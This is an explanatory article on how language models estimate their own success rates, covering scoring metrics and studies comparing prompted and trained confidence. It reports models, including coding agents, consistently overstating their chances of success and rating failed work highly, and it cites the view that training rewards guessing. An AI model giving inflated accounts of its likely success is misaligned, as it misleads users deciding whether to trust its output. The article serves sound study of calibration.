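# Training a language model to estimate its own success rate, compared with prompting it to self-assess

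## What a success rate is and how an estimate of it is scored

A large language model answers a question by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The model's success rate on a question is the share of its answers that would be correct over indefinitely many attempts. A good estimate of this rate would help a user decide whether to rely on the model, look up the answer or ask someone else.

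There are two main ways to get an estimate from the model itself. A user can ask for one, and the model writes something like "70%". Researchers call this prompted self-assessment, and the written number verbalised confidence. Alternatively, developers can record how often the model succeeds on a large set of questions and train it to predict those records, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Whether the training is worthwhile is largely a quantitative question, and the numbers are easy to misread because different papers use the same name for different measures.

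### One model, one question, one set of conditions

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, give a definition that makes the moving parts visible. They fix an answering policy, meaning a model together with the way it runs, and a grader that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The success rate on an input x is then

p(x) = Pr[grade = 1], for an answer drawn at random from the policy's response to x.

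The input x is the whole prompt, so the success rate on the same question can change when the rest of the prompt changes. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with public weights, to diagnose a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. They asked ten times with each of several versions of the case notes. The model was right twice with the history alone, four times with the history plus either the physical examination or the abdominal X-ray, and all ten times with the history, X-ray and rectal biopsy. Changes that carry no information matter too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the order of multiple-choice options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29.

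The policy includes more than the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Each model's weights stayed the same, but it wrote out its working before the answer only when the mode was on. Each model made eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded averaged 36.9% without reasoning and 13.6% with it.

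The policy also includes the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. A temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add to 1. Suppose the right answer is a single token with probability 0.4 at T = 1, and one wrong token has the remaining 0.6. The success rate is 0.40 at T = 1, about 0.31 at T = 0.5, and zero as T approaches 0, where the model always produces its most likely token. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, Althoubi at 0.6, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, at 0.5, so their success rates are not interchangeable.

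The last thing to specify is the grader, which decides whether an answer is correct. For trivia questions, Kadavath and colleagues compared the model's answer with the reference answer as strings of characters, and they put ten worked examples in the prompt mainly to get answers in the expected format. Tan and colleagues had another language model judge whether the two answers meant the same thing. A string comparison will mark some correct answers wrong because of their wording, and a model judge also makes mistakes.

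A model can succeed by guessing, so its success rate doesn't always reflect what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example, the request to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would succeed about three times in four. Blind guessing among four options likewise has a success rate of 0.25.

### Estimating the rate from samples

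Nobody can observe p directly when the answer is free text. The usual substitute is the sampled success rate, the share of K independent answers that are graded correct. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the standard estimator of pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) for c successes in n attempts, where C counts combinations. At k = 1 this reduces to c/n, the sampled success rate.

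The sampled rate is unbiased, so it is right on average over repeated draws, but any single draw carries error. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out, averaging K answers divides the variance of one answer's score by K. For a score of 0 or 1 that variance is p(1 − p), which gives

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/K).

At p = 0.5 the standard error is about 0.22 for K = 5, 0.16 for the ten samples that Li and colleagues used, and 0.09 for the thirty that Kadavath and colleagues used. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Extra answers help less with a benchmark average, because some of its variance comes from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* considers a case where difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance of the average by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers cuts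 it by more than two thirds. For a single question, the variance of the estimate keeps falling toward zero as answers are added.

The formula is unreliable for success rates near 0 or 1. Since p is unknown, people substitute the sampled rate, so a question with no successes appears to have a standard error of zero, even though its true rate may be above zero. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment on problems that a model had failed 128 times out of 128. When the model answered each problem another 128 times, it solved about 19% of them at least once. A model with a true success rate of 0.01 on a problem fails all 128 attempts with probability 0.99¹²⁸, or about 0.28. With ten samples, a question with a true rate of 0.1 yields no successes about 35% of the time.

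A model's success rate can be found without sampling when it answers a multiple-choice question immediately, without written working. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) used such questions and recorded the probability that each model assigned to the correct option. That probability is the exact success rate for that model and prompt. The method does not work for answers that follow a long chain of reasoning, because the probability of the final answer then depends on which chain the model happened to write.

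### Before the answer and after it

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes in-advance confidence, which a model gives before it attempts a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it gives once it has an answer. A model that reasons before it replies can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning and only then report how likely it is to succeed, so its estimate is no longer made in advance. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero on single-step coding tasks.

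Estimates made at different times usually also estimate different things. Kadavath and colleagues use P(IK), short for "probability that I know", for the predicted success rate on a question when no answer is shown. They use P(True) for the probability that a specific answer is correct. To obtain P(True), they show the model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability the model assigns to "true". *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the model receives its own earlier answer and states the probability that that answer is wrong.

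These two estimates have different ideal values. Suppose a model is asked for the third president of the United States and answers Thomas Jefferson nine times in ten and James Monroe otherwise. Its P(IK) should be 0.9. Its P(True) should be close to 1 when the proposed answer is Jefferson and close to 0 when it is Monroe. Even a perfect judge could separate all successes from all failures only if it saw the answers. A higher score for P(True) than for P(IK) may therefore reflect only the extra information, and it would be a mistake to compare the two as rival solutions to one problem. P(IK) helps in deciding whether to attempt a question, while P(True) helps in deciding whether to use an existing answer.

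### Consistency and correctness

A related quantity, output consistency, describes how concentrated a model's answers to one question are on a single answer. For a question with M options, Yax and colleagues define it as

consistency = 1 − H/log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over the options, a measure of spread that is zero when one option has all the probability and log M when every option has the same. The reference answer appears nowhere in the formula.

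On a question about the capital of Australia, with Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth as the options, a model that always chooses Sydney has a consistency of 1 and a success rate of 0. A model that guesses evenly has a consistency of 0 and a success rate of 0.25, so the less consistent model is better here. A model that always chooses Canberra, the correct answer, also has a consistency of 1, so the spread of answers doesn't distinguish it from the model that always chooses Sydney.

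Tan and colleagues define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives, with the same meaning, in its most likely response and in all fifteen random samples. On science questions, larger models made these errors about as often as smaller ones, or slightly more often, but made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The researchers then used Llama 3.1 8B to test a detector that measures disagreement among sampled answers. Its AUROC (a score explained below, on which random guessing scores 0.5) was 0.88 when it had to separate right answers from varying errors, but 0.46 when it had to separate right answers from self-consistent errors.

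Reasoning seems to make the problem worse. In Althoubi's comparison at fixed weights, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide was higher with reasoning on in all ten pairings of benchmark and model size. It was also higher in all nine pairings that remained usable when Althoubi restricted the comparison to problems on which both modes had erred at least twice. This restriction addresses the possibility that the reasoning mode makes fewer mistakes and is left with a different, harder set of problems.

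### Scoring the estimates

Suppose a model's true success rates on four questions are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so it gets half right on average. Forecaster A estimates 0.5 for every question. Forecaster B estimates 0.95, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6. A third forecaster gives the exact rates.

Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the average success rate. It is 0 for A and 0.775 − 0.5 = 0.275 for B. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a forecaster who gave 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 would show no overconfidence despite missing the success rate on every question by 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins, takes the absolute difference between the average forecast and the share of successes in each bin, and averages these differences, so errors in different bins can't cancel. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts. With one bin for each distinct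 forecast, the 0.7-and-0.3 forecaster has an ECE of 0.2. B's errors are 0.05 on the easy pair and 0.5 on the hard pair, so B's ECE is 0.275.

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because the model succeeds half the time when A gives 0.5. But A cannot tell an easy question from a hard one. Li and colleagues describe the same problem when evidence changes. In the Hirschsprung case, sampled success rates averaged 0.60 across the five versions of the notes they report. A forecaster who gave 0.60 for every version would be calibrated across them but would not help a doctor decide whether to order the biopsy.

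The missing quality is discrimination, which AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A's forecasts are all the same, so every comparison is a tie and A scores 0.5. For B, 90% of successes come from the easy pair and 90% of failures from the hard pair. The probability that the success is from the easy pair and the failure from the hard pair is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability that both are from the same pair, and so tie, is 0.18. B therefore scores 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

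The forecaster that knows the exact success rates also scores 0.90, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts and B has the order right. No forecast made in advance can do better, because the model fails one attempt in ten on an easy question, and the forecast for that question is the same whether the attempt fails or succeeds. The highest achievable AUROC therefore depends on the mix of questions, so 0.85 might be mediocre on one benchmark and nearly perfect on another.

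Correlation between forecasts and true rates also doesn't measure whether the forecasts are at the right level. Yax and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, to test whether trained estimates tracked accuracy or consistency more closely. It suits that purpose, but B's forecasts have a correlation of 1.0 with the true rates even though they are six times too high on half the questions. A's correlation is undefined because A gives the same forecast for every question.

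The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, responds to calibration and discrimination together. Write f for the forecast. The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected score on one question is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². Multiplying out and rearranging gives

expected Brier score = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is the randomness of the outcome, which no forecast can remove. The total is smallest at f = p, so a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to report anything other than their best estimate of p. In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.09 for every question, so a forecaster who knew p exactly would score 0.09. A's error adds 0.4² to this, for a score of 0.25. B's error adds 0.0025 on the easy pair and 0.25 on the hard pair, for an average score of about 0.216, so B beats A despite being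 overconfident.

Published Brier scores do not all follow this convention. Li and colleagues measured the squared distance between the forecast and the success rate over ten sampled answers, which reduces the luck term to p(1 − p)/10. Before scoring P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues labeled each question "known" if its sampled success rate was above 0.5 and "unknown" otherwise. The table applies all three conventions to the same forecasts.

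| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Exact rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Correlation with true rates | undefined | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AUROC, single outcomes | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, rates rounded at 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brier, single outcomes | 0.250 | 0.216 | 0.090 |
| Brier, sampled rates (K = 10) | 0.169 | 0.135 | 0.009 |
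| Brier, rates rounded at 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.181 | 0.010 |

On these questions, a Brier score of 0.10 would be close to the best possible under the first convention, but under the other two it would be about ten times the score from predicting the exact rates. This difference often distorts comparisons across papers, but not comparisons within one paper.

Chen and colleagues object more generally that ECE and the Brier score pool all questions and so cannot show whether a low forecast reflects poor self-assessment or a correct sense that the question is hard. They propose using the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives a language model of ability θ the probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)) of correctly answering a question of difficulty b. They fitted it to the answers of 20 language models, each under five styles of prompt, to 100 medical questions. This yields a reference probability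 for every model on every question without repeated sampling, but it relies on the strong assumption that all models share one ranking of questions from easy to hard. The reference probabilities therefore miss any gap in one model's knowledge that the others don't share. They are also not success rates in the sense used here. Chen and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where repeated attempts at a question would nearly all give the same answer, so a model's success rate on that question would be close to 0 or 1.

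### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose that success at a task brings a gain, failure a loss, and declining nothing. Attempting the task is worthwhile on average when p × gain exceeds (1 − p) × loss, that is, when

p > loss/(gain + loss).

The rule compares p with a fixed number, so ranking tasks correctly is not enough. Barkan and colleagues based an experiment on this rule, letting models accept or decline coding contracts that earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure, which puts the threshold at 0.5. On these terms, Forecaster B would accept all four questions in the example because its estimates imply a profit on each. It would gain an average of 0.80 dollars on each easy question and lose as much on each hard one, for a net of zero. A forecaster that knew the exact success rates would accept only the two easy questions and earn an average of 1.60 dollars in total,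 although both forecasters have an AUROC of 0.90.

Something close to this happened in the experiment, where the contracts were chosen so that each model could fulfil about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and could see its earlier results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began accepting about half of its offers and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero.

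The harm from overconfidence depends on the stakes. If failure cost three dollars instead of one, the threshold would be 0.75, and B would decline the hard pair and make the same choices as the fully informed forecaster. B's fault is also the easier one to fix. Anyone with a record of B's forecasts and their outcomes could learn that a forecast of 0.6 corresponds to a success rate of 0.1, and correct for it. Li and colleagues tried one such correction, Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from raw estimates to observed success rates. For the model Kimi K2.6 on emergency-department diagnoses, it lowered the Brier score of the untrained estimates from 0.219 to 0.124 and left AUROC unchanged at 0.686. Rescaling cannot improve the ranking of questions, and it needs graded answers to questions of the same kind.

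## The case for simply asking the model

Asking a model how likely it is to succeed requires no graded answers, which take time and money to collect and don't exist for many questions. Prompting also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't make the model worse at its main task. A user can add the same request to any question, in chemistry or in contract law, and get a number back within seconds.

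Prompting is often the only option, because many companies sell access to their models without releasing the weights or the probabilities behind the output. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, point out that a written estimate comes through the same text interface as the answer, so it is available even for these closed models. When the company replaces the model, the user can send the same prompt to the new version, while an estimator trained on the old version's results may no longer be accurate.

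A written number also has a technical advantage over the probability of the words in the answer. A model can phrase one answer in many ways, and has to divide its probability among them. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and a longer phrase naming George Washington as the first US president. One phrasing may therefore have a low probability because there are many alternatives, even if the model has little doubt about the answer. A written "90%" refers to the answer itself, however it is phrased. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, give this as one reason for using self-reports, and add that non-experts find them easier to understand.

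A request made before the answer might read:

> Do not answer the question below. State the probability, from 0% to 100%, that you would answer it correctly. Give only the number.
>
> Question: Which US state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013?

A request made afterwards might read:

> Question: Which US state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013?
>
> Your previous answer: Idaho
>
> State the probability, from 0% to 100%, that this answer is correct. Give only the number.

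The prompt without an answer elicits P(IK), and the prompt that includes "Idaho" elicits P(True). Researchers vary the wording and the scale. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, the model chooses among ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

### Token probabilities in 2022

Prompting can only work if the model already has some information about its chances of success and a suitable request brings it out. Kadavath and colleagues found early support for this in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest model's probabilities were well calibrated, so options with a probability of 70% were correct roughly 70% of the time. This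 held on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

The result depended on the format. Calibration was worse when the options had no letters and the model had to write out its choice in full. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the models chose that option too rarely. A model can do well on ordinary options by comparing them, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each option is correct on its own, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

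Kadavath and colleagues then tested P(True) on the models' own answers to questions in trivia, arithmetic, passage completion, school mathematics and programming. For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall. P(True) separated correct answers from incorrect ones better when the prompt also listed five of the model's own sampled answers before asking about one of them. The list lets the model compare answers, as when Thomas Jefferson appears twice and James Monroe once. The extra samples helped most on short answers and less on programming and school mathematics, where answers run to several lines.

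The model's probabilities were poor when the prompt had no graded examples from the same task, and were typically close to 50%. Twenty such examples made them reasonably well calibrated. Going from few examples to many mainly improved calibration and barely changed AUROC, so the model could already rank its answers before the examples improved its probabilities. The best results of 2022 therefore relied on a small amount of graded data.

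The researchers took all of these figures from the model's token probabilities, in a format they had chosen, and not from percentages the model wrote, such as "70%". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating the two as interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated written ones, or the reverse.

Most of the experiments also used models trained only to predict text, which rewards a model for matching the frequency of each possible continuation. Public chatbots are usually trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. This pushes probability toward the preferred answer, regardless of how often that answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues tested one set of RLHF models and found them badly calibrated, although raising the temperature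 to 2.5 largely fixed the problem. At that temperature, a probability of 0.95 on one of two options shrinks to 0.76. This correction requires access to the token probabilities, which users of closed models tend to lack.

### Written percentages

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether RLHF models are better calibrated when they write down their confidence. They gave five chatbots 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science exams), and all 817 from TruthfulQA. To estimate the probability a model assigned to its most likely answer, they sampled ten answers and counted how many agreed. They compared this share with the probability the model wrote next to its guess. Another version of the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable guess. They borrowed this idea from psychology,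 where considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence. The table gives the calibration errors for two of the models.

| Expected calibration error | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5, written probability, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, written probability, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
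| GPT-4, agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, written probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, written probability, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The written number was better calibrated in every case, though on SciQ the improvement was small unless the model had to produce four guesses. It helped less with discrimination, which Tian and colleagues measured as a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff. With one guess, GPT-4's score rose from 0.462 to 0.622 on TruthfulQA but fell from 0.950 to 0.937 on TriviaQA. Claude 1's score on TriviaQA fell from 0.915 to 0.839. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only model in the group with public weights, the gains in calibration were less consistent.

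The baseline is fairly easy to beat, since agreement among samples measures consistency rather than correctness. The results also depended on how the model was asked. When GPT-3.5 gave its probability in a separate message after the guess, instead of alongside it, its calibration error on TriviaQA nearly doubled, from 0.068 to 0.131. Asking it to reason step by step did not help. Tian and colleagues caution that they studied short factual questions and that results might differ on reasoning tasks.

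### Evidence from newer models

Recent models assess themselves well on questions of this kind. Meyer and colleagues put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, asking each for a short answer and the probability that it was correct in the same reply. A program compared the answers with the reference answers, and the researchers then checked by hand every answer it had rejected, accepting four from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet. They dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed. On the remaining 99 questions, AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet.

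The written estimates had Brier scores of 0.042 for DeepSeek and 0.049 for Sonnet. Giving each model's overall accuracy as the estimate for every question would have scored 0.083 and 0.074, so the written estimates carried information about individual questions. Agreement with three further answers predicted correctness much less well, with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. The models often repeated their mistakes. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers matched the original wrong one.

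These scores are fragile because they depend on so few errors. If DeepSeek had made a tenth error and rated it above every correct answer, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.956 to about 0.86. The hand check also covered only rejected answers, so it could raise the measured accuracy but not lower it.

Meyer and colleagues found that phrasing still matters. They kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again using two paraphrases of their original after-answer prompt. Depending on the model and the prompt, the confidence scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one paraphrase and 0.909 with the other. In a small test on longer text, DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and rated its confidence in every claim. Wikipedia articles supported 83 of the claims and contradicted five. The average confidence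 was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones, which leaves little room for a cutoff between them.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut et al., 2026) studied a task with many more errors. Seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters judged whether students' science answers satisfied an item in a marking scheme, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. This written confidence had an average calibration error of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five runs and 0.235 for the probability of the verdict token. It had the lowest calibration error on all three datasets, for both small and large models, and used a fifth as much compute as five runs.

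But all three methods were weak. The written confidence had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on the dataset and model size, so it was only slightly better than chance at identifying wrong verdicts. Its average Brier score was 0.223, worse than the score of about 0.19 from using each model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every verdict. Across the written confidences and token probabilities, 86% were above 0.8, though the models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. A school that wanted an error rate of at most 10% could have used the written confidence to automate 31% of the larger models' verdicts on one set of short answers, but only 4% on long chemistry answers.

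Without graded answers, a user can't tell whether a new task resembles the trivia questions or the marking. Prompting can produce an estimate without them, but checking whether the estimate is any good requires some. A user who has graded answers can also add a summary of the model's past results to the prompt, but prompting then loses part of its cost advantage.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own effort and ability usually predicted failure better than their ratings of confidence. They had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their effort, ability, understanding and confidence from 1 to 10, along with three qualities closer to emotion, such as pleasantness. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better on recall. On average, each model's most informative rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points above that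 of confidence. This somewhat overstates the benefit to a user, who would have to choose a rating before seeing the results. Turning an effort rating into a probability of success would also require graded answers.

### Judging an answer and predicting success

Most of this evidence comes from judging existing answers, and much of it involves short factual questions. Judging an existing answer is easier than predicting success in advance, partly because an advance estimate cannot account for whether a particular attempt will be lucky or unlucky.

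In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) removed most of this luck by running the models at temperature 0. The experiment covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models on nine datasets. In nearly all settings, the models' written estimates were still better after answering than before. The gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that the question alone does not. Before the answer, AUROC on factual recall was 0.61 for both the closed and the open models. That is far below the scores Meyer and colleagues reported, even though both studies used TriviaQA. The studies used different models and selected questions differently, so timing cannot explain the whole gap.

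Seeing the answer can also mislead a model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares prompts that present an answer as the model's own with prompts in which the user supplies it, and finds that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. Estimates that barely vary are little use for ranking, so the case for prompting applies mainly to larger models.

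Some favourable evidence comes from asking models to assess themselves before they answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline hard questions after reflecting on their confidence, effort and ability. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer, and this rose to 41.5% when it first reflected on all three qualities. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly benefited, going from 52.4% to 53.2%.

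Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested whether a model could predict its success on much harder problems. The model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, had to choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, each of which it thought it was at least as likely as not to settle, and state a probability for each. After the researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, the model settled nine of the remaining 87. Its average stated probability was 0.617, about six times the actual rate of 0.103. Some of this overconfidence may come from the selection, since a model that picks problems with high estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated.

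The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the highest-rated problems. The probabilities themselves were too high. They implied about 54 solutions, while the model settled nine problems.

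## How and why prompted estimates go wrong

Prompted estimates are also too high for routine programming tasks, where automated tests can grade thousands of attempts. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of the 1,140 short Python tasks in BigCodeBench, a public collection of coding problems. They told each model not to solve the task yet, warned it that failing after predicting success would have serious consequences, and asked for only a percentage. Each model attempted every task separately, so the researchers could compare its average estimate with its actual success rate.

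Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models were not reliably better at estimating their success. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and ranking, measured by AUROC, seemed to improve, but the GPT and Llama families showed neither trend. Most Claude models ranked tasks worse than several GPT and Llama models. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

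Asking for only a percentage kept the models from solving the task before estimating, but also from analysing it in writing. A bad estimate might therefore reflect too little thought more than poor self-knowledge. Longer tasks avoid this problem because a model can think about them in its hidden reasoning before estimating, but cannot finish them there.

### Estimates during longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require fixing a real bug in an existing software project. The models worked as agents, running commands and reading the results to decide what to do next, with a limit of 70 commands per task. After each command, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

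All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after submission than after their first command. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse, so too little thinking time is unlikely to explain the poor estimates.

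The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the work and later fell below its starting point. At first, their estimates climbed faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which separated the two groups. But the estimates on failed tasks kept rising, and the gap closed. Several Sonnet models ranked tasks much better again when they reflected on their finished work.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied harder repairs with newer models. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. One agent attempted the repair, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the attempt, the estimating agent could read the project but not run any code. During the attempt it saw a partial record of the work,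 and afterwards it saw the proposed change. The table gives the average estimates.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After a quarter of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After half of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After three quarters of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
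| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have been more accurate than using its individual estimates. This would have produced Brier scores (lower is better) of about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, compared with 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36 for the estimates made after the work. The models mostly overestimated their success. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at or above 0.7, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 0.3.

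Seeing the finished work did not improve the ranking. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With so few tasks, these differences could be chance, since the 95% interval for GPT's advance estimates alone runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the estimating agent from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent first estimated a 45% chance that a repair to the web browser qutebrowser would succeed, because the coding agent might not know the exact name of a setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy-looking solution, but the solution failed.

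In Kaddour's experiment, estimates made during the work fell as it went on, whereas those of Barkan's Sonnet models rose. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates ended up too low, at 17% against an actual success rate of 27%. But the estimates fell by nearly the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Claude's fell slightly more on successful attempts, by 0.46 compared with 0.38. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Kaddour's estimating agent was reviewing unfinished work that wasn't its own, with instructions to look for signs of confusion. The direction of drift may well depend on these differences.

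Telling the reviewing agent to search for bugs lowered its estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. For GPT, the drop was almost the same on successful and failed solutions, so the bug search didn't help tell them apart. Platt scaling, the correction fitted to past results, cut GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed solutions, and AUROC rose to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The bug search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

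### Correct solutions that fail the tests

All three benchmarks grade code by running tests, and a test can reject a correct solution, for instance by requiring an error message that the task never specified. A model that gave such a solution a high probability of being correct would look overconfident even though its estimate was right.

Let s be the measured success rate and r the share of rejected solutions that are actually correct. The true share of correct solutions is then s + r(1 − s), so faulty tests add r(1 − s) to the measured overconfidence. If a fifth of GPT-5.2 Codex's rejected solutions were correct, faulty tests would account for 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 of its measured overconfidence of 0.38 after the work, or about a third.

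The gap would disappear only if 58% of the GPT solutions that the tests rejected were correct, as well as 71% of Gemini's and 47% of Claude's. Gemini's advance estimates would be accurate only if nearly all its rejected solutions were correct. Faulty tests could considerably inflate the measured overconfidence, but they would have to be extremely common to account for all of it. Tests can also accept wrong solutions, which makes overconfidence look smaller than it is.

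Faulty tests also make the estimates look worse at ranking solutions than they are. If wrongly rejected solutions receive the same distribution of estimates as accepted ones, the measured AUROC is (1 − r) × A + r × 0.5, where r is the share of rejected solutions that were wrongly rejected and A is the AUROC that perfect tests would give. With r at one fifth, GPT's measured 0.58 corresponds to a true value of 0.60, which is still poor.

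If a faulty test rejects a correct solution that the model expected to pass, whether the model's forecast was wrong depends on what the user wants to predict. It was wrong as a forecast of the model's score, because the success rate depends on how solutions are graded, but it was right for a user who only needs working code.

### Training that rewards an answer

One proposed cause is that training teaches models to answer instead of admitting ignorance. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites Kalai and colleagues (2025) for this view. If an exam gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than a blank earns. A model trained to raise its score on such an exam would learn to guess.

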